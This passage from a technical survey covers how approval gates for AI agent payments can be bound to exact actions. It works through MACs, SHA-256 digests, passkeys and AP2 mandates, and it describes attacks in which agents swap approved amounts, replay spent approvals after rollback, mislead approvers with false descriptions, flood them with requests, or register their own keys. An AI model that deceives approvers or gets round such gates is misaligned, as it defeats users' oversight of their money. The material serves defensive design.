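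In LangGraph and Agno, someone who holds the paused task could change the printer's 120 euros to 1,200 and then send only "approve". Kumar had reproduced this substitution in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and the audit found it still present in 3.1.3. Pydantic AI takes the action from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, a later piece of the developer's own code can alter what an earlier piece approved.

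The eight rows exclude Smolagents, which has no approval step, and the general question-and-answer functions of CrewAI and AutoGen, which aren't tied to an action. The team only read OpenClaw's code, and didn't run its tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. It also excluded 32 results that rested on judgment. The counts don't cover whether the agent can reach the approval code, because most of these frameworks run that code in the agent's own process and would fail automatically. The results describe default behaviour, which a careful developer can improve.

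### How a rollback revives a spent approval

A rollback returns the agent to an earlier saved state, usually after a crash, but doesn't reverse payments made since that state was saved. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to get two payments from one approval in LangGraph without editing any stored data. LangGraph saved the state after the user approved an invoice. The next step paid the invoice and then requested a receipt from a server that the attacker controlled. The server caused a failure before LangGraph could save the result. After recovery, the saved state still listed the invoice as approved but unpaid, so the agent paid it again.

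Banks can catch some repeat payments by refusing a reference number they have already seen. This failed in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) because the model generated a new reference after each restore. All 10 restores produced a duplicate transaction, compared with none in 10 runs without a restore. If the gate stores the reference with the approved payment and resends it unchanged, the bank may recognise the repeat.

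Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to a point before it had used a single-use approval token, so its context showed the token as unused. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again for a different action in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used tokens refused it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) requires a restored agent to get fresh authorization records instead of reusing old ones that were already used. Few systems are designed for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

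### Repairing the stored record

The order of the repairs matters because the later ones provide little protection if the agent can write to the gate's records or read its keys.

1. Keep approval records outside the agent's reach, in a store that neither the agent's tools nor its framework can write to. A separate process under its own account is the minimum, and a separate machine is better.
2. Put only an identifier in the run state. When the agent resumes, the gate looks up that identifier and executes the action in its own record, whatever details the agent sends along.
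3. Authenticate each record with a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short code computed from the record and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid code for a changed record.
4. Include the session, an expiry time and the permitted number of uses in the record. Count the uses in a separate ledger, and mark the approval as spent before sending the payment.

The gate stores a record *r* = (identifier, session, action, expiry, permitted uses) together with the code *t* = MAC(*K*, *r*), where *K* is the key. Before acting, it recomputes the code from the stored record and checks that the result matches *t*. The record should contain the whole action or its digest, and the encoding must mark where each field ends so that two different records can't produce the same bytes.

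Suppose the user has approved one payment of 120 euros to the printer, and the approval is valid for ten minutes. Each kind of tampering then fails a different check.

| What happens | What still looks right | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the amount to 1,200 euros | Session, expiry, uses | The MAC no longer matches the record |
| Someone copies the record to another session | MAC, expiry, uses | The session in the record differs from the current one |
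| A backup restores the record after the payment | MAC, session, perhaps expiry | The ledger lists the approval as spent |
| Someone deletes the user's later cancellation | Everything in the approval record | The ledger expects one more record than the store contains |

If the attacker edits the session name in the copied record, the MAC check fails instead. Builders most easily overlook the backup case, in which an old record still passes the MAC check. Writing "not yet used" inside the record wouldn't help, since the backup contains those words too. For the same reason, a restore must not roll back the ledger along with everything else. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which restoring the password store Vault brought back a single-use token. If an operator has to restore the ledger itself, the safe course is to cancel every open approval and ask the users again.

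Fei and colleagues tested a similar design that protects the user's messages. It tags each message on arrival and checks that the list of messages is complete and in order before anything derives permissions from it. Across 608 trials with eight kinds of attack, it never accepted a forged, replayed or incomplete list. In all 76 transcripts, a version without the completeness check accepted a list that was missing a later message. Checking took less than half a millisecond per request. They also note that MACs are unnecessary if the agent can't write to the store at all. MACs are needed when records pass through files that the agent can edit, such as saved sessions.

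A MAC can't prove to a bank or a court that the user approved, because anyone who can check it holds the key and could also have created it. It also protects only what the gate put into the record, so if the gate recorded a wrong account number, the record would still pass the check.

"Always allow" settings need the same protection and narrower limits. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, such a grant covers one tool in one session. It fixes the recipient and account, caps the amount and the number of uses, and expires, so the printer's next monthly invoice would normally need a new approval. Even with these limits, the grants had mixed effects when simulated users faced attacks that redirect an approved action to a new recipient. For a user who read the approval card but sometimes missed details, the grants cut the attacks' success rate from 20% to zero. For one who often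 approved without reading, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses.

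## Binding an approval to one exact action

Even when a protected store shows that nobody has changed the gate's record of an approval, the record may be too vague. An unaltered note that the user approved "the payment to the printer" could still fit a payment of 1,200 euros to the wrong account. The approval has to refer to one fully specified payment, and the gate has to compare that payment with the one the agent eventually tries to send.

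### The procedure

The gate carries out all of these steps itself, because a misled agent could falsify any step left to it.

1. The gate takes the action the agent proposes and writes it in *canonical form*, a fixed notation in which the same action always produces the same bytes. Call the result *A*.
2. It computes the digest *h* = SHA-256(*A*). SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into 256 bits, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.
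3. It creates a fresh identifier *id* and a random number *n* that it will never use again (a *nonce*). It stores these with *A*, *h*, the session and an expiry time, and sets the status to "pending".
4. It shows the user a description generated from *A*. If the user approves, the approval covers *c* = SHA-256(canon(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*)), where canon is the canonical notation and *tag* is a fixed label for approvals. The label prevents a value made for another purpose, such as signing in, from passing as an approval. The status becomes "approved".
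5. When the agent returns with *id*, the gate checks the session and the expiry time. It recomputes the digest of the stored *A* and confirms that the approval covers it. If the agent has sent the details of the action again, the gate puts those into canonical form too and compares their digest with *h*.
6. In one indivisible step, the gate changes the status from "approved" to "spent". If the status was anything else, it stops.
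7. It runs the stored *A* and ignores the agent's copy.

Depending on the product, an approval can cover *c* with a signature from the user's device or with a keyed code from the gate, like the codes for stored records. In both cases, changing *A* changes *h* and therefore *c*, so the old signature or code no longer matches.

The digest identifies what the user approved but not on which occasion. If the user makes two payments of 120 euros with identical details, both have the same *h*, and only the identifier distinguishes them. The nonce is a precaution in case the gate issues the same identifier twice, for instance after someone restores an old database.

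### The printer's payment, changed and repeated

Suppose the stored payment lists the bank, the user's account, the printer's account, the amount (12,000 cents), the currency (euros), the invoice number and the session (s1). Its digest is h1, and the user has approved it under the identifier p1.

| What the agent sends | What the gate finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| p1 with the same payment | h1, session s1, status "approved" | The gate pays and marks p1 as spent |
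| p1 with 1,200 euros | h2 instead of h1 | The digest comparison refuses it |
| p1 with another payee's account | h3 instead of h1 | The digest comparison refuses it |
| p1 from session s2 | The record names s1 | The session check refuses it |
| p1 a second time | h1 and s1, but status "spent" | The status check refuses it |
| p1 with no details | Nothing to compare | The gate pays the stored 120 euros, once |

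The last row is the arrangement already recommended for the run state. It is still worth checking any details the agent does send against h1, because a mismatch is good evidence that something has tampered with the task.

The status check can fail if two requests arrive together. If the gate reads "approved" for both before it writes "spent" for either, it pays twice. The database must therefore write "spent" only if the status is still "approved", and it must report which request succeeded.

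A signature alone doesn't stop an approval from being used twice either, as the restored token in the rollback tests showed. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's proposal and not a standard, therefore requires the component that carries out the action to keep an online store of used approvals. The signed data also include the approval's intended recipient, so a different service has grounds to reject the approval.

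If the bank never answers, the outcome is unknown, so the gate needs a record of how far it got. IETF's *Action Evidence Boundary* (2026), also an individual proposal, therefore sets a strict order. The software marks the approval as used, saves a durable record that a dispatch is pending, and only then sends the request. After an error, the approval stays marked as used while the software checks what happened.

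The checks in the table don't cover facts outside the payment itself. If the user paid the invoice by hand while the agent waited, p1 would still pass every check. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe approvals that expire after 15 minutes and software that rechecks such facts immediately before execution. In their example, the software confirms that a course quiz still has no attempts and is still unpublished. For the printer, the gate could look for the invoice number among the bank's recent payments.

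Step 7 is also difficult in a browser. If the bank offers a programming interface, the gate can send the stored payment itself. On an ordinary web form, the page's scripts build the request, often with extra values that the gate can't produce. The gate then has to intercept the outgoing request, convert it to canonical form and release it only if its digest is h1. The Verifiable Action Card makes a narrower version of this comparison. A full comparison needs a reliable way to read each site's requests.

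### How the encoding can break the scheme

SHA-256 works on bytes, so the protection is only as good as the gate's method of turning actions into bytes.

If the same action can produce different bytes, the gate refuses legitimate requests. JSON, the usual text format for structured data, allows this in several ways. AegisAgent (2026), a small open-source project, had to specify field order, spacing, number format and how to write special characters so that four programs in different languages would compute identical digests. The usual starting point for such rules is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785. Storing money as whole cents avoids most of the trouble with numbers.

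The opposite fault is more dangerous. If a gate joins the account number and the amount with nothing between them, account 71 with 200 euros and account 7 with 1,200 euros both give 71200. A user who approves the first payment has also approved the second, and no digest function can distinguish them. The same fault can occur in *c* if the gate joins the digest, the identifier and the nonce without marking where each ends. Named fields in a canonical JSON object prevent both.

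A gate can also create this fault through deliberate normalization, if it removes too much. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a canonical form in which actions with the same meaning become identical, whatever software or protocol produced them. This helps when one policy has to cover many tools, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway lowercases email addresses, which is usually harmless, but it also reduces web addresses to the scheme, host, port and path. On some sites the part after the path contains the recipient or the amount, so a browsing agent's gate would have to keep it.

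An attacker can change anything left out of *A*. If *A* omits the currency, an approval for 120 euros also covers 120 pounds, and if it omits the repeat setting, the same approval covers 120 euros every month. The same applies to fields that identify the caller. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes an early design for an approval token that left out the agent and the session, so a helper agent could have passed the check by presenting the main agent's approval.

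Extra fields also cause problems. An email tool might accept a blind-copy field that the approval code doesn't recognize, or a payment tool might accept two amounts. If the code adds the amounts, 10,000 and minus 10,000 total zero. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway rejects any field that the tool hasn't declared, allows only one amount and one currency per call, and never adds amounts.

### Approving one action and running another

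Under Kumar's general invariant, a decision may authorize an operation only if the complete operation at the moment of use is materially equivalent to the one the person reviewed. The decision must also still be valid for the current principal (the person or account behind the request), task and scope. The word "materially" leaves room for judgment. When a digest is used, the designer makes that judgment in advance by choosing the canonical form.

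Kumar tested four products, using mock payments and harmless commands. Two allowed the substitution described earlier. One of these checked that the run had no approval outstanding and that the call had the right identifier, but it didn't compare the arguments. The other ran whatever the shared task contained when the approver resumed it. That attack depended on an access policy that let a non-approver edit the pending task, and it failed when Kumar used a policy that forbade such edits.

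Another product's approval dialog showed only part of a shell command, so the mismatch existed before the user answered. The product then ran the whole command. All three attempts to exploit this succeeded on one release. The next release compared the complete command with the approved text and rejected all three attempts. It still ran an unchanged command.

Pausing a task, saving it and resuming it later is not enough to cause the fault. The OpenAI Agents SDK, which served as the negative control, also does this, but it keeps a canonical record of the approved call. When Kumar changed the saved call and left its identifier alone, the SDK raised an error and ran nothing in all three trials on each of two versions.

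Kumar counted an attack as successful only if an attempt to run the harmful action directly had failed. This rule excluded one early release of a vulnerable product, where the attacker didn't need anyone's approval. The cases are therefore convincing examples, but they can't show how common the problem is, because Kumar chose the products to illustrate different failures.

Kumar recommends rebuilding the complete operation at the last point of authorization, after the software has filled in defaults, expanded templates and resolved every argument. The gate then compares the result with the approved description and requests approval again if they differ in any way that matters. Forbidding others to edit a pending action also worked in the tests, but it is less general because some products change pending actions for legitimate reasons.

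The comparison must also run on every route to execution. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for an extension to a website-management system, describes two interfaces for approving an agent's actions, only one of which had a digest check. A check inside the function that executes the action would have covered both. According to the same record, if the software failed to save who had approved a destructive action, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway.

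Weng treats binding as one of four conditions for what the paper calls *Consent Integrity*:

- A trusted program generates the description from the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security.
- The user sees and answers it over a channel the agent can't draw on or answer.
- No other action runs under the resulting consent.

Weng's prototype implements the binding with a digest of the canonical action. It relies on the protected channel and on the agent having no way around the mediating program. Describing actions faithfully proved much harder than implementing the binding. Of 1,330 commands that abuse trusted tools, the prototype passed 10.0% without a warning. Of 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect.

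Weng's definition requires the program to tell the user when it can't explain an action. A user who sees that message on most commands will probably stop reading it. Payments should be easier to explain than shell commands, since an amount and an account number need little interpretation, but a web request full of unexplained codes is also hard to interpret.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of components for controlling agents, includes an approval protocol that ties an approval to the action. ADR 0030 specifies this protocol. An ADR, or architecture decision record, documents one design choice, its context and its consequences. ADR 0030 was accepted on 11 June 2026, and Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* defines "accepted" as implemented.

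According to Kodathala and colleagues, the protocol hashes a canonical description of the action, consumes the approval at execution and stops if any check fails. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so later edits can be detected. According to Kumar's summary, approvals also expire, approvers must authenticate themselves and the software validates the action again at execution.

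Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against the code and considered it the strongest outside design they tested. If an action was changed after approval, it failed with a digest mismatch. Adding a recipient changed the digest. Each approval could be used only once, and a model's recommendation couldn't complete a step reserved for a person.

The tests revealed two weaknesses, and the project had already disclosed the cause of one. The code writes decimal numbers the way Python does instead of following RFC 8785, so a checker in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This causes wrongful refusals but doesn't let a changed action through. The code also opened 50 pending requests without refusing any, because ADR 0030 leaves volume limits to the surrounding product.

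The surrounding product also has to display the approval card and prevent the agent from accessing it. ADR 0030 doesn't include the user's signature over the action. An auditor who finds this protocol in a browsing agent can be fairly confident that it prevents substitution and replay, but still has to check where the approval comes from.

### The ASU reference design

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), as a defence to measure against. They stress that they didn't invent digest-bound approval, which ASU combines with a carefully designed approval card and a passkey on the user's phone.

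For the printer's payment, the agent sends the proposed call to the gateway and gets back only an opaque identifier. It never sees the card or the value to be signed. The user opens the approval page on the phone, reads a card generated from the stored call, and releases the passkey. The phone signs

*c* = SHA-256(canon(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)),

where *g* is the digest of a standing permission if the user ticks "allow similar", and is empty otherwise. The signature therefore covers the limits of that permission as well as the present payment. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as consumed and runs the stored call. If the agent sends different details, nothing runs.

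ASU can also leave execution to another service. It then issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the intended service, an expiry time and a token number. The service must accept each token number only once.

The researchers tested four attacks that begin after the user approves something. One baseline was an *unbound* approval, in which the user approves the run or session with a passkey but does not approve the particular call.

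| Attack after approval | Unbound approval | Other bound designs | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the details of the call | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use a spent approval again | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stretch a standing permission to a new recipient | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Redirect an approved file path to another file | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The unbound baseline failed every time, even though it used a real passkey on a separate device. A strong signature doesn't protect against substitution if the signed data don't specify the action. One-time codes failed in the same way when the attacker changed the details or redirected the file path, because a code contains no information about the call it authorizes.

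The 20% comes from the simulated approver who sometimes missed details, not from a failure of binding. The other designs offered no standing permission in this test, so the new recipient appeared on a fresh card.

Each attack in these tests followed a fixed script. When the approver's behaviour involved chance, each combination of attack and design had 20 trials. More trials would hardly change the zeros, because a digest comparison gives the same result every time. The zeros show that this implementation works as designed. The scripts didn't search for fields that the canonical form misses, and a more inventive attacker might find one.

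ASU adds little overhead. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a proposed call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check a passkey approval. These times exclude network delays and the user's reading time. In 97 harmless tasks with simulated approvers, ASU blocked nothing by mistake and asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task.

### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also analysed ASU in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Their model covers any number of sessions and gives the agent every power the researchers could justify. The agent chooses all the calls and explanations, sees everything the gateway returns, including signatures, and can send the gateway any message.

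Under three assumptions, an action runs only if the user has already approved that action or a standing permission that covers it. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

| Assumption | Attack without it | What the signature still shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, and the user approves 500 to an attacker | The user's device signed the payment of 500 |
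| Only the holder of the device can register the user's first passkey | The agent registers its own key and approves its own calls | Nothing about the user |
| The page that requests the signature shows the matching card | The page displays one action and obtains a signature for another | Which action the device signed, but not which one the user saw |

The last assumption is necessary because a phone doesn't display the value it signs with a passkey, so the user relies on the web page to show it. ASU serves the page from its own gateway, so a misled agent can't alter it, but anyone who took over the gateway's website could.

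An audit can easily overlook the assumption that the user registered the passkey, since registration happens long before any payment. ASU requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register the user's first passkey. If a product lets the first caller register a key, someone other than the user could register it and produce valid signatures.

Single use needs none of the three assumptions and depends only on the gateway's own record. When the researchers removed the step that consumes an approval, single use was the only main property that failed. When they replaced the passkey with a shared-key code, binding and single use still held, and only the proof to outsiders was lost. A builder who doesn't need that proof can therefore bind actions without public-key signatures, provided that the gateway actually receives the user's own answer.

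The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. It does not cover expiry times, free text that a standing permission allows to vary, or actions that bypass the gateway.

### A genuine approval of the wrong action

Binding ensures that an approval matches the stored action, whatever the user believed when approving it. In tests with AgentDojo attacks, ASU's card cut the success rate of forged descriptions from 54% to 3% when the approver compared the card with the task. Although the digest was correct every time, the card made no difference for the approver mentioned earlier who believed whatever the agent wrote, if the card still included the agent's explanation.

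The approval card must make different actions look different, just as the canonical form keeps them distinct. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's server show the user a form with a question. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went ahead after the user chose "accept". ASU's card marks the type of each value, makes invisible characters visible and puts every recipient in the title.

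Showing only part of the action is also risky. In a test where the agent described its actions honestly, a card showing just the payee and the amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. Both designs bound the approval to every field, so the difference came from what the simulated approver could see.

An attacker can also keep sending requests until the user approves one. When the agent flooded a simulated approver with requests and ASU had no limits on volume, the approver always gave in eventually. With fairly strict limits (one waiting card per session, six calls a minute, and a lockout after three refusals), flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, and the other bound designs did equally badly. The limits reduced the number of chances but didn't make any single decision more careful. The approver's error rates are assumptions, so these percentages don't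 predict how real people would behave. The weakness doesn't depend on the exact rates, though, because each request carries a correct digest and eventually receives a genuine approval.

Requiring approval less often helps only if the gate still covers the right actions. If it requires approval only for larger sums, an attacker might split 1,200 euros into ten payments of 120. In the tests, splitting a payment always succeeded when the policy checked each payment separately, but never when ASU also checked the total over a period. ASU's default policy requires a new approval after five actions, or 200 dollars, in ten minutes.

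### Effects outside the recorded call

Wang's study of the coding agent Claude Code shows that binding an approval to one exact action has a limit, even when the approval is genuine and the call is exactly the approved one. Wang gave the model ordinary tasks in prepared environments, with no attacker manipulating it, and checked whether an earlier approval ended up covering more than its text suggested.

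The proposed defence is a token with seven fields:

*token* = HMAC(*k*; principal, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry).

HMAC is a common kind of message authentication code, and *k* is its secret key. When the user had approved a pattern of commands in advance, no particular command existed yet, so the arguments field held the digest of the pattern. Wang then replayed the recorded runs, 19 or 20 for each type of failure, with a check that required a matching token.

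| What went beyond the approval | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 94.7% | 0% |
| A session used an approval assigned to an earlier session | 100% | 0% |
| An approved test command read a file outside its stated scope | 100% | 100% |
| An approved commit also saved an unrelated edit | 45% | 40% |

The token stopped the helper agent because the agent field differed. The session result is somewhat weaker evidence because Wang made up the session name for the earlier approval instead of recording a real one. Three live runs for each of these two failures matched the replay.

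However, none of those live runs completed the user's task. Wang had decided in advance that an approval for the main agent doesn't extend to its helpers, but some users might want it to. A product with this rule needs a way for users to approve helpers separately.

In the commit example, the user approved one exact command for saving changes to a project. The project also contained a script that ran automatically before every save and added all changed files. The agent issued the approved command word for word, and the script added an edit that the user hadn't meant to include. The small drop from 45% to 40% comes from a single run in which the model added a harmless second command, so the text no longer matched what the user had approved.

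Wang's definitions explain why the token could not help. An approval goes wrong if it doesn't admit the call, or if running the call in the machine's current state has any effect outside what the approval permits. A check on recorded fields can detect only the first problem. In the commit example, the call was right but the machine's state led to an unapproved effect, so binding the literal text more tightly would not have prevented it.

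Wang's protocol never gives the key *k* to the agent, but the prototype stored it in a file that the agent's user account could read, and the check didn't cover the tool for reading files. An agent that found the file could have made its own tokens.

For a browsing agent, the nearest equivalent of the approved command is a click. If the gate binds the approval to pressing the button labelled "Pay" on a certain page, the page's script still controls what the press does, and the digest of the click matches regardless. If the gate binds the approval to the outgoing request instead, the script can't change the request without breaking the match. The website can still do more than the request's fields show, such as starting a subscription under terms that appeared elsewhere on the page. The gate can't detect this at the moment of approval, so it has to check the service's record afterwards or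 use an interface where the service promises to carry out only the named payment.

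## Approving on a separate device, and signed payment mandates

The gate's own keyed code binds an approval to an action at least as tightly as a signature from the user's phone, but only the signature can prove the approval to outsiders. A bank or a court can check it with the user's public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

### How a passkey signs an approval

A passkey is a pair of keys. The private key stays on the user's device, and the service stores the public key. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, was designed for logging in. The site sends a *challenge*, normally a random number, and the device signs it. Kodathala and colleagues instead use *c*, the value computed from the action's digest, as the challenge, so that the signature serves as an approval of the action.

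1. The gate sends *c* to the approval page on the user's phone.
2. The phone's browser writes *c* and the page's origin into a record called the client data.
3. The user reads the card and passes the fingerprint, face or PIN check.
4. The device computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *authenticator data* ‖ SHA-256(*client data*)), where *sk* is the private key and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The authenticator data include a flag for whether the device verified the user.
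5. The gate checks *s* with the public key, then checks the flag, the origin and that the challenge is the *c* it sent.

Because the browser supplies the origin, a fake approval page on another site can't get a signature that the gate will accept. One-time codes lack this protection, so a copied approval box can collect them.

The device doesn't show the user what it is signing. This hardly matters for signing in, because the device signs a random number that the user couldn't interpret anyway. A digest of the payment would be just as unreadable. To display the payment itself, the device would need the whole action and trusted software to turn it into readable text.

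### Whose key is it?

A signature proves nothing about the user if the agent could register the first key, as the formal analysis of ASU showed. Replacing a lost phone raises the same problem, because if a user can add a new passkey from an ordinary signed-in session, an agent in that session may be able to add one too. Passkeys that sync between devices are also a risk, since the key may end up on the laptop where the agent runs. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, recommends that approvers use passkeys that stay on one device.

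### Linking a code to the amount and the payee

EU Regulation 2018/389 requires a payment code to be specific to the amount and the payee, and both must be shown to the payer. As Kodathala and colleagues summarize the rule, changing either one must also invalidate the code. This is called *dynamic linking*.

A linked code is safer than an ordinary one even when the user types it into the agent's chat. The agent can read a code for paying the printer 120 euros, but it can't use that code to send 1,200 euros or to pay someone else. If the agent has already entered the attacker's account as the payee, the code will be linked to that account, and the user has to notice the wrong payee. The rule as summarized also covers only the amount and the payee, so a setting that repeats the payment every month would need separate protection.

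Builders who want an answer from the user's phone have several options.

| Answer from the phone | What the user sees | Could it release a different action? | What a third party can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-time code | Whatever the agent or page displays | Yes | Nothing about the action |
| Push approval | The text that the requesting software sends | Yes, unless the gate ties the answer to a stored action | Usually only the gate's own record |
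| Signature over payee and amount | Those two fields | Not with another payee or amount, but other fields need separate binding | The payee and the amount |
| Signature over the whole action | A card with every field | No | The whole action |

Sending a push approval to a separate device doesn't help if the agent writes the text. When agents lied about what they were doing in the AgentDojo tests, a phone card worded by the agent did no better than a one-time code. In a scripted test of the same lie, with an approver who sometimes missed details, every attack got through with the agent-worded card, while 10% got through with a card built from the action.

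One-time codes also did slightly worse against repeated requests, which succeeded 65% to 70% of the time, because passing the code along added another prompt. A Visa publication that Kodathala's group cites proposes a push approval in which the user signs a summary of the request. Third parties can check the signature, but they learn only that the user signed the summary, so it matters who wrote the summary.

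Showing only the payee and the amount is a reasonable compromise for a bank transfer, where those fields cover most of the risk. It suits a browsing agent less well because the agent also sends messages and grants access.

### Asking through an authorization server

Many companies could adopt approval on a phone without building their own passkey protocol. OpenID's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA) lets an application ask an authorization server to contact the user on another device. *Rich authorization requests*, an OAuth extension, let the application describe the action in structured fields instead of a broad scope. When the two are combined, the application sends the payee and amount to the server, which asks the user to approve the payment on their phone. If the user approves, the server issues a token for that payment. Auth0, an identity company, documents this kind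 of approval for agents.

The main advantage over an ordinary OAuth consent screen is that the agent's browser never displays a button the agent could press. Kodathala and colleagues point out two of the approach's weaknesses. First, the server issues a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it, and the user signs nothing. Second, the details shown on the phone come from the application's backend, so if the agent can write them, the user may be approving a false description.

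A related standard called DPoP ties a token to a key held by the application, so a stolen token is useless without that key. DPoP doesn't add the user's signature. The service that carries out the payment must compare the payment with the details in the token, or the approval isn't tied to that payment.

### Within the mandate, or approved by a person?

A *mandate* is a statement signed by the user that limits what an agent may do or buy. Mandates save the user from approving every step, but they make records ambiguous. A log entry that reads "authorized" could mean that the user approved this payment or that the payment fell within limits the user set last month.

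Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, records the difference. It's for coding agents that sign in to services, but the distinction would also be useful in a browsing agent. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware where the model can't reach them. The user signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry time, and the actions that need fresh approval.

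Each time the agent acts, the authenticator signs a record of the action that includes two flags. The flag *mb* means the agent is acting within its mandate, and *ha* means a human approved this specific action. When *ha* is set, the record must also carry the user's own passkey signature over the record's hash. A service should check that signature before accepting *ha*, because otherwise its only evidence that the user was involved is the authenticator's signed record.

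This would let websites accept routine requests from an agent but require the account holder to approve a new access grant, which they currently can't do. The record also names the site. The software that runs the agent takes that name from the live connection, so a misled model can't set it.

Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and the security argument is informal. On most desktop systems, the authenticator can't get hardware proof of which program is requesting a signature, and its software check fails against an attacker with administrator rights. Websites would also have to support the design before it could help anyone.

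### Payment mandates with the user present or absent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, applies mandates to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that the shopping agent uses a language model and treats the agent as a potential attacker. The user gives consent on a *Trusted Surface*, which must not use a language model. In AP2, a *closed* mandate describes one finished purchase, and an *open* mandate states limits on a later purchase.

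Suppose the printer takes orders through AP2 and the user is present.

1. The agent puts together the order, and the printer signs the resulting checkout, which lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the printer and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout.
3. The Trusted Surface shows the contents to the user, who approves them, and the mandates are signed.
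4. The user's payment provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the payment.
5. The printer compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor collects the money.

If anyone changes the order after the user approves it, the hashes no longer match. This is the same kind of binding as in an approval gate, except that several companies check it independently.

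When the user will be absent, they approve open mandates in advance. These could allow a purchase of up to 120 euros from the printer before Friday. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. Once the agent has an order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the printer and the payment provider check that the purchase is within the limits.

| | User present | User absent |
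|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | This order and its payment | Limits on a later purchase |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The user, or a provider the verifiers trust | The agent |
| Ganesan's equivalent | A human approved this action | Within the mandate |

AP2 also lets a merchant bring an absent user back to confirm, for instance when the request doesn't name a specific product.

An auditor should check whose key signed the mandate. The 2025 version of AP2 described a signature by the user, typically with a key in the device's hardware. Version 0.2 also accepts signatures from agent providers on a trusted list. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which adds AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, likewise allows either a key published by the platform or one tied to the user's payment credential. If the platform signs, a valid signature shows only that the platform vouches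 for the user's approval. A faulty or compromised platform could put a valid signature on an approval the user never gave.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code, and every attack on its binding failed. The code stores the amount in a single whole-number field, so an attacker can't offset one amount with another. It identifies payees by ID instead of display name, and it rejected attempts to extend a mandate to another payee or currency.

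The remaining problems were in the sample approval card and in what AP2 leaves to developers. The card shows a name the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same to the user. A limit on total spending works only if the developer stores earlier purchases and adds them up. Without that, two payments each under the limit both went through.

AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, but AP2 treats that agent as untrusted, so the merchant and the payment provider need their own records of what the agent has already spent.

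According to Kodathala's group, Jiang and colleagues (2026) formally analyzed AP2 and three other payment protocols using Tamarin and found consistency issues across all four.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that need no forged signature. They listed 48 threats to AP2 v0.2, rated eight of them high, and demonstrated those eight on a test system they built. In one demonstration, a user who will be absent for the purchase asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than 50 dollars.

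- A change to the agent's instructions has weakened the rule for when to warn the user about a limit.
- The merchant's terms claim that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of headroom, and its price tool returns a range without naming a payee.
- The agent drafts an open mandate that allows 80 dollars and any payee.
- The Trusted Surface presents both as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves.
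- The merchant charges 80 dollars for the camera, and every signature is valid.

The user did approve these limits, so nobody forged an approval. The signature shows which limits the user accepted, but not that they match what the user asked for, because the merchant influenced them before anyone signed. Aviv and colleagues recommend fixed rules outside the model, so that a merchant's text can report a price but can't raise the maximum. The Trusted Surface should show the exact maximum, state when any payee is allowed, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. To check the maximum, it has to get the user's limit from somewhere other than the agent's draft, much as Hossen's gate takes its envelope from the user's task.

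In another demonstration, similar to the message flaws in browser extensions, a payment provider accepted a call because it came over a legitimate merchant's channel, although merchants weren't supposed to use that function. The fix is to require each call to carry a signed statement of the caller's identity and role. The high-rated threats also include tampering with unsigned risk data, which could stop a payment provider from asking the user for extra confirmation.

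The eight high ratings are a poor guide to which threats matter most for approvals. Each rating averages an ordinary severity score with a score for agent-related factors, such as autonomy and memory. Replaying a mandate has a higher ordinary severity score than poisoning the agent's context (8.9 against 8.3), but its final score is only 6.3 to 6.7, below the cutoff of 7.0, because replay depends less on agent-related factors. An auditor of an approval path should still test for replay.

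### How widely are payment mandates used?

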